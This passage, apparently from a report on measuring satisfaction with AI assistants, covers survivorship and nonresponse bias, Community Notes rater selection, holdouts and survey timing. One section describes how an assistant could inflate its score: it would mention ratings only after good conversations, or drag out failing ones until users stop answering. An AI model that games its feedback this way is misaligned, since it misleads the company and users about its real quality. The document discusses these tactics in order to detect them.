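Suppose 1,000 people used an assistant last month, of whom 600 were satisfied and 400 were not. This month, 80% of the satisfied users return but only 50% of the dissatisfied ones, leaving 480 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied users. Another 200 earlier users come back after a break, and 60% of them are satisfied. The assistant now has 600 satisfied users out of 880, so a survey of active users gives 68%, even though true satisfaction is 60%.

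In general, if s is the true share of satisfied users and d is the gap between the two groups' chances of returning, the error is approximately

s(1 − s)d / (1 − (1 − s)d).

With s = 0.6 and d = 0.3, this is 0.072 / 0.88, or about 8 points. The approximation assumes that the number of active users stays about the same between periods. It is another case of the covariance formula, with the chance of returning in place of the chance of getting a survey.

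The gap of 0.3 is an assumption, and Xiu and colleagues measured a much smaller one. They sampled one request from each of about 14,000 US smartphone users of an assistant and had people judge whether the response was helpful. They compared how soon users came back, adjusting for factors such as the device, the type of request and how active the user had been. An unhelpful response made people less likely to return, but the gap peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about a day and was no longer significant after about a week. In the formula, a gap of 3.2 points would raise a true score of 60% by only 0.8 points.

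That figure probably understates the problem, because one bad response is not the same as being dissatisfied with the whole product. Small monthly gaps also add up when people leave for good. If 2% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users leave every month, and nobody joins or changes their mind, 471 of the original 600 satisfied users and 216 of the original 400 dissatisfied users will remain after a year. A survey of those who remain would put satisfaction at 68.5% instead of the original 60%, almost the same error as the one-month gap of 30 points produces.

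The remedy is to fix the cohort at the start. The company picks 1,000 users at random in January and keeps all of them in the sample, emailing those who have stopped using the product. In the example, the full cohort would still give 60% if everyone answered. Xiu and colleagues similarly recommend sampling from a fuller list of users instead of only the active ones.

But people who have left are hard to reach. If none of the 313 who left replied, satisfaction in the cohort could be anywhere from 47% to 78%, depending on what they thought. The company can at least publish the score with the share of the cohort that is still active, so readers can tell when satisfaction rises while many users are leaving. It also needs to start a new cohort from time to time, since people who joined in January can't show what the product is like for newcomers.

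Newcomers matter because many of them leave early. In a separate sample of 5,000 users over six months, Xiu and colleagues used *perplexity* to measure how unusual each request was. The score is higher when a sentence is harder for a language model to predict. "What is the weather" scores low, while a question about how many inches of snow to expect scores high. In the first month, new users' requests scored 30% higher on average than those of existing users, then gradually became more like them. New users who soon dropped out averaged 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful response to requests with high scores.

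Some new users therefore left, while others learned to ask only for what the assistant could do. A fixed cohort corrects for the users who left, but not for those who adapted, who may honestly report being satisfied because they have given up on harder requests. The company can look for this by comparing the cohort's requests in its first month with those a year later.

### Random raters on Community Notes

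People who choose when to give feedback can differ from the rest as much as people who stay differ from those who leave. The social network X can check for this in Community Notes, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then publishes the notes that people who usually disagree find helpful.

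Most raters choose which notes to rate. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) studied 184 million ratings from about 1.3 million people and found that 20% of raters supplied about 80% of the ratings. The most active raters were also the most politically polarised, judging by whose posts they tended to defend, and they repeatedly rated notes about the same authors.

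Nudo and colleagues then reran X's published algorithm without the ten most active raters. Of the 152,565 notes that the algorithm had published, 4,587 (3%) were no longer published. That is a lot of influence for ten people out of more than a million, but it does not show that they were wrong about those notes, since removing careful raters would also leave some notes short of support.

Simulations suggest that letting raters choose which notes to rate causes some errors by itself. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave the algorithm artificial ratings of notes whose true quality they knew. When raters preferred notes that shared their own political bias, the algorithm missed more helpful notes, and more of the notes it published were unhelpful. Both errors fell when raters preferred notes from the other side. But with a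 realistic number of ratings, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes even when raters had no preference for either side's notes. In the simulations, 5% to 20% of raters could also block the notes they targeted.

X also shows some notes to randomly selected users and labels their ratings "population sampled" in its public data. It has announced a safeguard against manipulation that uses these ratings. If a note is about to be published but the randomly sampled raters give it a significantly lower score, their ratings can override those of the people who chose to rate it. X keeps the algorithm and its guide in a public repository.

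Random selection makes coordinated rating much harder. Suppose 100 people out of a million volunteers agree to promote a note. If anyone can rate it, all 100 will. If X instead asks 1,000 volunteers at random, the expected number of conspirators among them is 0.1. Those asked can still choose not to rate, so nonresponse may still bias the ratings.

The random ratings can also be held out and used to test a rule for publishing notes. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) proposes a rule that would publish more notes, and sooner. Apart from some extra safeguards, it publishes a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for five notes that X published in the past, on each of eight measures of support and opposition. Laprevotte kept the random ratings out of the rule and then used them to grade the results. Of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule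 would have published 35,945 that X had not.

In the ordinary ratings, these additions did about as well as the notes X published, with a median "not helpful" share of 6.4% compared with 6.7%. But random raters rated the additions lower. Leaving out the middle option, 85.8% of their ratings of the additions were "helpful", compared with 90.8% for X's notes. The two measures are not exactly equivalent, but selection probably explains the discrepancy. The rule selects notes that have met little opposition in the ordinary ratings, so their low share of "not helpful" ratings is partly a result of the selection. With random raters, the additions did about as well as the notes that X published and the rule rejected, which scored 86.5%.

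Held-out answers lose some of their value each time someone uses them to make a choice. Laprevotte considered the random raters' grades when deciding how strict to make one of the rule's safeguards. This probably made little difference, because there were only three settings to choose from. A company that checked its holdout after every update and kept only the updates that did well there would gradually turn the holdout into another training set.

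X's safeguard creates a similar conflict, since ratings that help decide which notes to publish cannot independently test those decisions. This matters more now that AI writes many of the notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system called the Community Writer produces 52% of the notes that raters find helpful and X shows widely. Community feedback guides its training, so it could learn to please the people who rate most often. X could test for this by using half of the random ratings in its safeguard and keeping the other half out of both the Community Writer's training and the publishing decisions.

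### What a holdout costs

The most obvious drawback is lost data, though a company that never surveys 5% of its users gives up only about 5% of its answers, a small loss for a large survey. Keeping answers out of training is a greater loss when answers are rare. At Kuaishou, fewer than one video view in 10,000 produces an answer, so a holdout of 1,000 answers would take more than 10 million views, and the comparison would still miss most gaps of 2 points.

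Keeping people on an older version can also delay improvements for them. Suppose a company withholds an update from 50,000 of its million users. If the update raises satisfaction from 60% to 63%, the holdout leaves about 1,500 people dissatisfied who would have been satisfied with the update. If the update only makes the assistant more flattering, the 50,000 may be better off without it. The main justification for the holdout is that the company doesn't know at the start which is true. That justification ends once the answer is clear, so the company should set an end date and a rule for stopping early. Security fixes and corrections of dangerous errors should go to everyone at once.

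Choosing holdout users at random is fairer than giving the older version to, for example, everyone on a free plan or in a poor country, and it makes for a better comparison. It does not settle whether users should have a say in being held out. Paying customers may reasonably object to getting an inferior product so that the company can measure the difference. Users who never get a survey lose a way to complain, so they should have a feedback form they can open themselves.

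The company could tell all its users that it tests different versions and let them opt out, without revealing who has which version, since knowing could influence their answers. The opt-out should come before the random draw. If people can switch only after they are assigned the older version, the most frustrated will leave the group, and those who remain will make the older version look better than it is. The company should still let people leave later, but it should count them in their original group when it compares the results. The findings will then apply only to people who agreed to take part, who may differ from those who refused.

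## What does it cost in responses and coverage?

A company that gives up control of survey timing loses some answers, because a survey that appears at a random moment usually gets fewer responses than one timed to suit the user. Someone who has just finished a task is looking at the screen and has a few seconds to spare. A random prompt may interrupt their work or appear after they have left the room, and no schedule can reach every user. Duan and colleagues expected LinkedIn's response rate to rise greatly when it moved its product surveys from email to a pop-up straight after use.

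### Random prompts in daily life

Researchers have measured how random timing affects responses in experience sampling, a method that questions people repeatedly during daily life, usually through their phones. In *Effect of experience sampling schedules on response rate and recall accuracy* (2019), van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues questioned 20 people at random times, at regular intervals, or when they unlocked their phones. The questions were about phone use, so the researchers could check the answers against the phones' logs. Asking at unlock produced a higher response rate and more accurate answers.

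A larger experiment separated the effect of unpredictable timing from the effect of inconvenient timing. *Side Effects of Experience-Sampling Protocols* describes a four-week study in which 395 people received up to four prompts a day. Prompts were scheduled either at the same times every day or at random times within set periods, and they appeared either at the scheduled time or when the person next used the phone after it. Each person spent one week on each of the four combinations.

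| Share of prompts answered | Shown at the planned time | Held until the next phone use |
|---|---|---|
| Same times every day | 31.8% | 54.2% |
| Random times | 33.0% | 55.2% |

Prompts sent at random times got slightly more responses here than prompts sent at fixed times. The difference came from the early morning, when the fixed schedule sent its first prompt at 7 a.m. and many people were probably asleep. Holding prompts past their planned time raised the response rate much more. At these rates, collecting 1,000 answers takes about 3,100 prompts if they appear at the planned time and about 1,800 if they are held. The gap may be smaller in surveys that leave prompts up for longer than the 15 minutes allowed here. Holding prompts delayed answers by about half an hour on average but did not change the moods people reported.

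A company can keep the survey's timing unpredictable and recover many of the lost answers by secretly picking a random moment and then showing the survey the next time the user opens the product. The assistant won't have done anything in the new session yet, so the question has to be about earlier use. Users who never return won't see the survey.

Waiting to send a prompt until the participant next uses their phone is much safer than letting an event trigger it. Lathia, Rachuri and colleagues (2013), in *Contextual Dissonance*, asked 22 people about their mood for a month and changed the trigger each week. People said they were alone 33% of the time when the prompt followed ordinary screen use, but 61% of the time when it followed a sound picked up by the microphone or an hour of silence. Average negative mood was 2.05 after a call or text message and 1.39 after screen use.

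The sample was small and some people dropped out, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the phones' sensors showed the same problem. People were moving in about 11% of all daytime periods, compared with 33% of those with a call or text. A study that sent prompts only after calls and texts would make its participants look three times as active as they were.

Lathia and colleagues also warn that random prompts may miss rare events. A random schedule gives such events their correct share of the answers, but if that share is 1 in 500, even 1,000 answers will include only about two.

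### Tired of surveys

People also answer frequent surveys less often as time goes on. In the 395-person experiment, the odds that someone would answer fell by about 1.6% a day, or about 35% over four weeks. Someone who answered half the prompts at the start would answer about 39% by the end.

Users also get surveys from many other companies. In *Survey overload*, Wahba (2025) quotes an executive at Qualtrics, which sells survey software, saying "survey fatigue is real". Wahba also reports that people with strong opinions in either direction are more likely to answer than those in between.

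When users with extreme views answer more often than others, the score can be distorted even if the two extremes seem to balance. Suppose 10% of users are delighted, 50% mildly satisfied, 30% mildly dissatisfied and 10% furious, and that 10% of the users at each extreme answer but only 2% of the others. The survey would show 56% satisfied, close to the true 60%. Now suppose an update makes a fifth of the mildly satisfied users delighted. The true share of satisfied users is still 60%, but the score rises to 64% because delighted users answer more often than mildly satisfied ones.

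A cool-off period reduces fatigue from a company's own surveys, but not from everyone else's. A company may get more answers by asking a single question and telling users what it changed as a result. Wahba describes an airline customer who is considering leaving because the airline never responded to her detailed feedback.

### Who does not answer

Let r be the response rate, μr the average satisfaction of people who answer, and μn the average of those who don't. Duan and colleagues give the error from nonresponse as

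population mean − respondent mean = (1 − r)(μn − μr).

Suppose 30% of users respond, and 80% of respondents and 60% of non-respondents are satisfied. The score is 80%, but the true satisfaction rate is 66%. The true rate minus the score is 0.7 × (60 − 80) = −14 percentage points. When the response rate r is very low, 1 − r is close to 1, so the score is off by almost the whole difference between the two groups.

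LinkedIn's response rate in its mobile app survey was about 0.6%. In the US, 0.96% of active job seekers responded, compared with 0.16% of inactive ones. LinkedIn's score is the share of enthusiastic recommenders minus the share of critics, on a scale from −100 to 100. It was 22.1 points higher among active job seekers. If the 0.6% overall rate also applied in the US, and every member belonged to one of these two groups, active job seekers would make up about 55% of members but supply 88% of the answers. That would raise the score by (0.88 − 0.55) × 22.1, or about 7 points.

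Low response rates also mean that a company has to interrupt many people who don't answer. At a 1% response rate, collecting 1,000 answers takes 100,000 invitations. Collecting that many answers every month with a 90-day cool-off period requires at least 300,000 users.

Inviting people at random does not solve this problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official records of how many American adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. One survey invited random samples of active Facebook users and received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's survey invited random households and received about 75,000 responses each time it ran. By May 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high and the Census Bureau's was 14 points too high.

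Part of the error came from people the surveys could not reach, such as adults who did not use Facebook. The Census Bureau had a phone number or email address for only about 81% of the households on its list. Nonresponse probably also contributed. In both surveys, people with degrees were much more likely to take part than other adults, and they were more likely to be vaccinated.

### Can an assistant influence who answers?

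An assistant can raise its score through nonresponse even if it cannot influence the survey schedule. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied and everyone gets a survey. If 30% of satisfied users answer but only 15% of dissatisfied ones do, the company receives 180 good answers and 60 bad ones, for a score of 75% instead of 60%. This has the same effect as surveying satisfied users twice as often.

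An assistant could create this difference without knowing whether a survey was due, by mentioning how helpful ratings are at the end of good conversations but not bad ones. It could also draw out a failing conversation until the user was too tired to answer a survey. An audit of the draws would not detect either tactic, because every survey would still appear on schedule. HCAHPS has a similar weakness, since hospitals may encourage patients to respond and staff could encourage some patients more than others.

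The company should therefore stop the assistant from mentioning surveys and check conversations for requests for ratings. The log should record whether each survey appeared on screen and whether the user answered, dismissed or ignored it. Anthropic already records when a Claude Code user selects "Dismiss". With this log, auditors can compare response rates after different kinds of conversation, using labels from an independent classifier. If an update raises the response rate after easy tasks but not after hard ones, any rise in the score may come from a change in who answered.

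Satisfied people may be more willing to answer a survey even when the assistant does nothing to influence them, so a difference in response rates does not prove manipulation. A sudden change in that difference after an update is better evidence, especially if the company gave the update to a random half of users. Even then, the auditors can compare only groups that their labels distinguish, so they cannot see whether dissatisfied users within a group have stopped answering.

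### How wrong could the score be?

Without any information about the people who did not answer, a company can still calculate the lowest and highest possible values of true satisfaction. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply this method to election polls. If a share m of respondents is satisfied, the true share must lie between

m × r and m × r + (1 − r).

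The lower bound is the satisfaction rate if everyone who did not answer is dissatisfied, and the upper bound is the rate if they are all satisfied. With a 30% response rate and 80% satisfaction among respondents, the bounds are 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% and 24% + 70% = 94%. The width of the range always equals the share of people who did not answer. These bounds leave out sampling error, which would widen the range a little.

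In a New York Times poll before the 2024 US presidential election, callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 (about 1.4%) took part. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump. The published margin of error was 2.8 points, but without any assumptions about the voters who didn't take part, his support could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

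Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters report a *total margin of error*, which includes the largest possible error from nonresponse. If a pollster with N answers reports the midpoint of the range, this margin is

½ × √(r²/N + (1 − r)²).

In the satisfaction example, the midpoint is 59%, and with 1,000 answers the total margin of error is 35 points. Collecting 100,000 answers at the same response rate would leave the margin at 35 points, while raising the response rate to 60% would cut it to 20 points.

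The worst-case bounds are usually far too pessimistic. Election polls with very low response rates tend to miss by only a few points, so the people who don't respond are rarely as different from those who do as the bounds allow. But an assistant trained on survey answers could learn to make the two groups differ more, which is a reason to take the bounds more seriously here than in an ordinary poll.

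A company can narrow the range if it has good evidence about the people who did not answer. For instance, if their satisfaction must be between 60% and 80%, overall satisfaction is between 66% and 80%. That evidence should come from outside the survey, since assuming that non-respondents resemble respondents would hide the problem the company is trying to measure.

The lower bound is also useful by itself, because it equals satisfied answers divided by invitations. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example discourages more dissatisfied users from answering, so that 5% of them respond instead of 15%. The score rises from 75% to 90%, but satisfied answers remain 18% of invitations. The assistant could still raise this figure by persuading more satisfied users to respond, so the company should publish it alongside the score and the response rate.

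### Weighting, reminders and payment

The simplest remedy for nonresponse is to give more weight to answers from groups that respond less often. Weighting by job-seeking and activity lowered LinkedIn's US score by 6.5 points and its German score by 10.9, but its Indian score by only 0.6. A more elaborate statistical model gave similar results.

Weighting works only if the people who answer resemble those in the same group who don't. If dissatisfied job seekers are less likely to answer than satisfied ones, giving job seekers the right total weight will not correct the score. After weighting, the Census Bureau's vaccine survey matched the population by education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high. Dominitz and Manski add that weighting can increase the error. Duan and colleagues point out that to find out how much bias remains after weighting, a company would have to find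 another way to reach the people who did not respond.

Reminders reach people who were busy the first time, but they add to fatigue and do little to persuade people who have decided not to take part. The New York Times poll placed more than 190,000 calls to its 113,000 voters and still had a response rate of 1.4%. Reminders can still help reveal non-response bias. If people who answer after a second invitation are much less satisfied than those who answered the first, people who never answer may be less satisfied still.

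Payment can greatly increase participation, but it does not attract everyone equally. In *Can Happiness Apps Generate Nationally Representative Datasets?*, Ludwigs, Veenhoven and colleagues (2019) invited members of a German household panel to record their happiness in an app for a week, which took about an hour and a half. Without payment, 3.9% took part in 2015, compared with 20% of a different group offered a €50 voucher in 2016. Payment may not explain the whole increase, because the researchers did not assign it at random and the 2015 interviewers had no instructions to help people install the app.

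Even with the voucher, older people were less likely to take part, partly because fewer of them had smartphones. The voucher did not significantly raise participation among people in their seventies. In the nonresponse formula, payment therefore raises r but may widen the gap between μn and μr. A company that pays for answers should pay the same amount whatever the user says and check that people are not clicking at random to collect the money.

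### Following up a random few

A better approach is to follow up with a small random sample of the people who did not answer. In 1946, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, proposed mailing a cheap questionnaire and then interviewing a random subsample of the people who had not returned it.

Suppose a company surveys 1,000 users, and 300 answer, of whom 80% are satisfied. The company picks 70 of the other 700 at random and phones each of them until they answer. If 42 of the 70 are satisfied, or 60%, the estimate is

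0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 60% = 66%.

Each of the 70 represents ten people who did not answer, so the estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 full responses. Its 95% margin of error is about 8 points. But the original score of 80% was 14 points too high, and its margin of error of about 4.5 points did not reflect that error.

The method depends on reaching nearly everyone in the subsample. If only 35 of the 70 answer the phone, and 60% of those are satisfied, the company still knows nothing about the people represented by the other 35. True satisfaction could then be anywhere from 45% to 80%, before allowing for sampling error. This range is half as wide as the original 24% to 94%, but still too wide for many decisions.

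People may also be more polite to a caller than to a pop-up. The company can test this by phoning a few people who have already answered the pop-up and comparing each person's two answers. The callers should not work for the product team, and they should not phone anyone who has asked not to be contacted.

When only 1% of users respond to the pop-up, the follow-up supplies 99% of the weight in the estimate, so the company would do better to invite a few hundred people and spend its money on persuading most of them to answer. The third survey that Bradley and colleagues examined is an encouraging example, with only about 1,000 answers per round. They came from an online panel that the polling company Ipsos recruited by post, giving tablets and internet access to members who had none. Its estimate was about 4 points off in May 2021, and its confidence interval contained the official figure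 in 10 of 11 rounds.

### Use that no survey reaches

Some use of a product never leads to a survey, so even a perfect response rate would not make the score complete.

A survey that appears at the end of a task misses users who abandon the session. This is probably its most damaging gap, because people often give up when the assistant is not helping. Asking at the next visit or by email reaches some of these users.

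Users can also turn surveys off, sometimes without meaning to. In Claude Code, the survey disappears if the user turns off the collection of usage statistics or sets a general "do not track" option. The score therefore leaves out people who care about privacy but would happily rate the product. The company should respect these choices and publish the share of use they exclude, if it can estimate that share without tracking the people who opted out.

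Employers may decide whether their staff receive surveys. Microsoft lets administrators turn off surveys in its office software and in Copilot, its AI assistant, for everyone or for selected groups, and it does not offer them to customers in its US government environments. If employers tend to turn surveys off for staff under the most pressure, such as those in a call centre, the score will leave out people who may have the least patience with a slow assistant. Claude Code's survey has wider coverage in one respect, because it is on by default even for customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service, where Anthropic turns most other reporting off by default.

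When a program runs a coding agent every night, nobody is there to answer a survey, and the engineer who reads the results in the morning may never open the agent's interface. The company can measure such work by whether it passes tests or has to be redone, and should report those results separately. The company should also mark sessions in which an AI agent operates the product for someone, since the agent might click a rating just to close the pop-up.

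Very rare events, such as an agent deleting someone's files, may produce too few answers even at a higher survey rate, so the company may need to investigate every case separately.

### A large triggered survey or a small random one?

A company may have to choose between many answers from a well-timed survey and a few from a randomly timed one. It can compare the two by their mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. The square root is a typical error in percentage points. In the table below, true satisfaction is 60%.

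| Survey | Answers | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered, large bias | 10,000 | 15 points | 0.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Triggered, small bias | 10,000 | 2 points | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Random, everyone answers | 200 | 0 points | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Random, some nonresponse bias | 200 | 5 points | 3.4 points | 6.0 points |

With a bias of 15 points, the 10,000 triggered answers are about as accurate as 11 random ones. With a bias of only 2 points, they match about 570 random answers, so the triggered survey is more accurate than a random survey of 200. But the company can't estimate the bias from the triggered answers alone. It also needs a random survey with good follow-up.

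The vaccine surveys show that the larger bias is realistic. Bradley and colleagues estimate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly answers were only as informative as fewer than 10 answers from a perfect random sample. The survey's error also grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it misstated the trend as well as the level.

However, a small survey is not automatically accurate. In India, an online survey with a median of 25,000 answers estimated vaccination only as accurately as a random sample of about 2 people would, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023). A more carefully designed survey with about 2,700 answers was only as accurate as a random sample of 9. Collecting fewer answers helps only if the company uses the savings to reduce the bias.

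Triggered surveys are still valuable for finding faults. Suppose a product has a million sessions a month and an error affects 1 in 500 of them. A survey after each error, with a 10% response rate, would collect about 200 descriptions of what went wrong each month. These descriptions, like the reports that Claude Code drafts, are useful even if they are not representative.

Ratings that users volunteer are useful in the same way. Microsoft's Copilot dashboard shows employers a "Satisfaction rate" based on every thumbs up and thumbs down from the past 28 days. An employer can use it to spot a sudden fall in one department's ratings and ask why. The rate is a weaker guide to overall staff satisfaction, since nobody invited a random sample of staff to answer.

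If a company runs both random and triggered surveys, it should calculate the score from the random one and keep the triggered answers for engineers. The triggered survey also must not affect who gets the random one. If every user who encounters an error gets a triggered survey and then a 90-day cool-off period, the random survey loses the users who encounter the most errors. The random draw should therefore ignore cool-off periods that a triggered survey started, even if a few people get two surveys close together.
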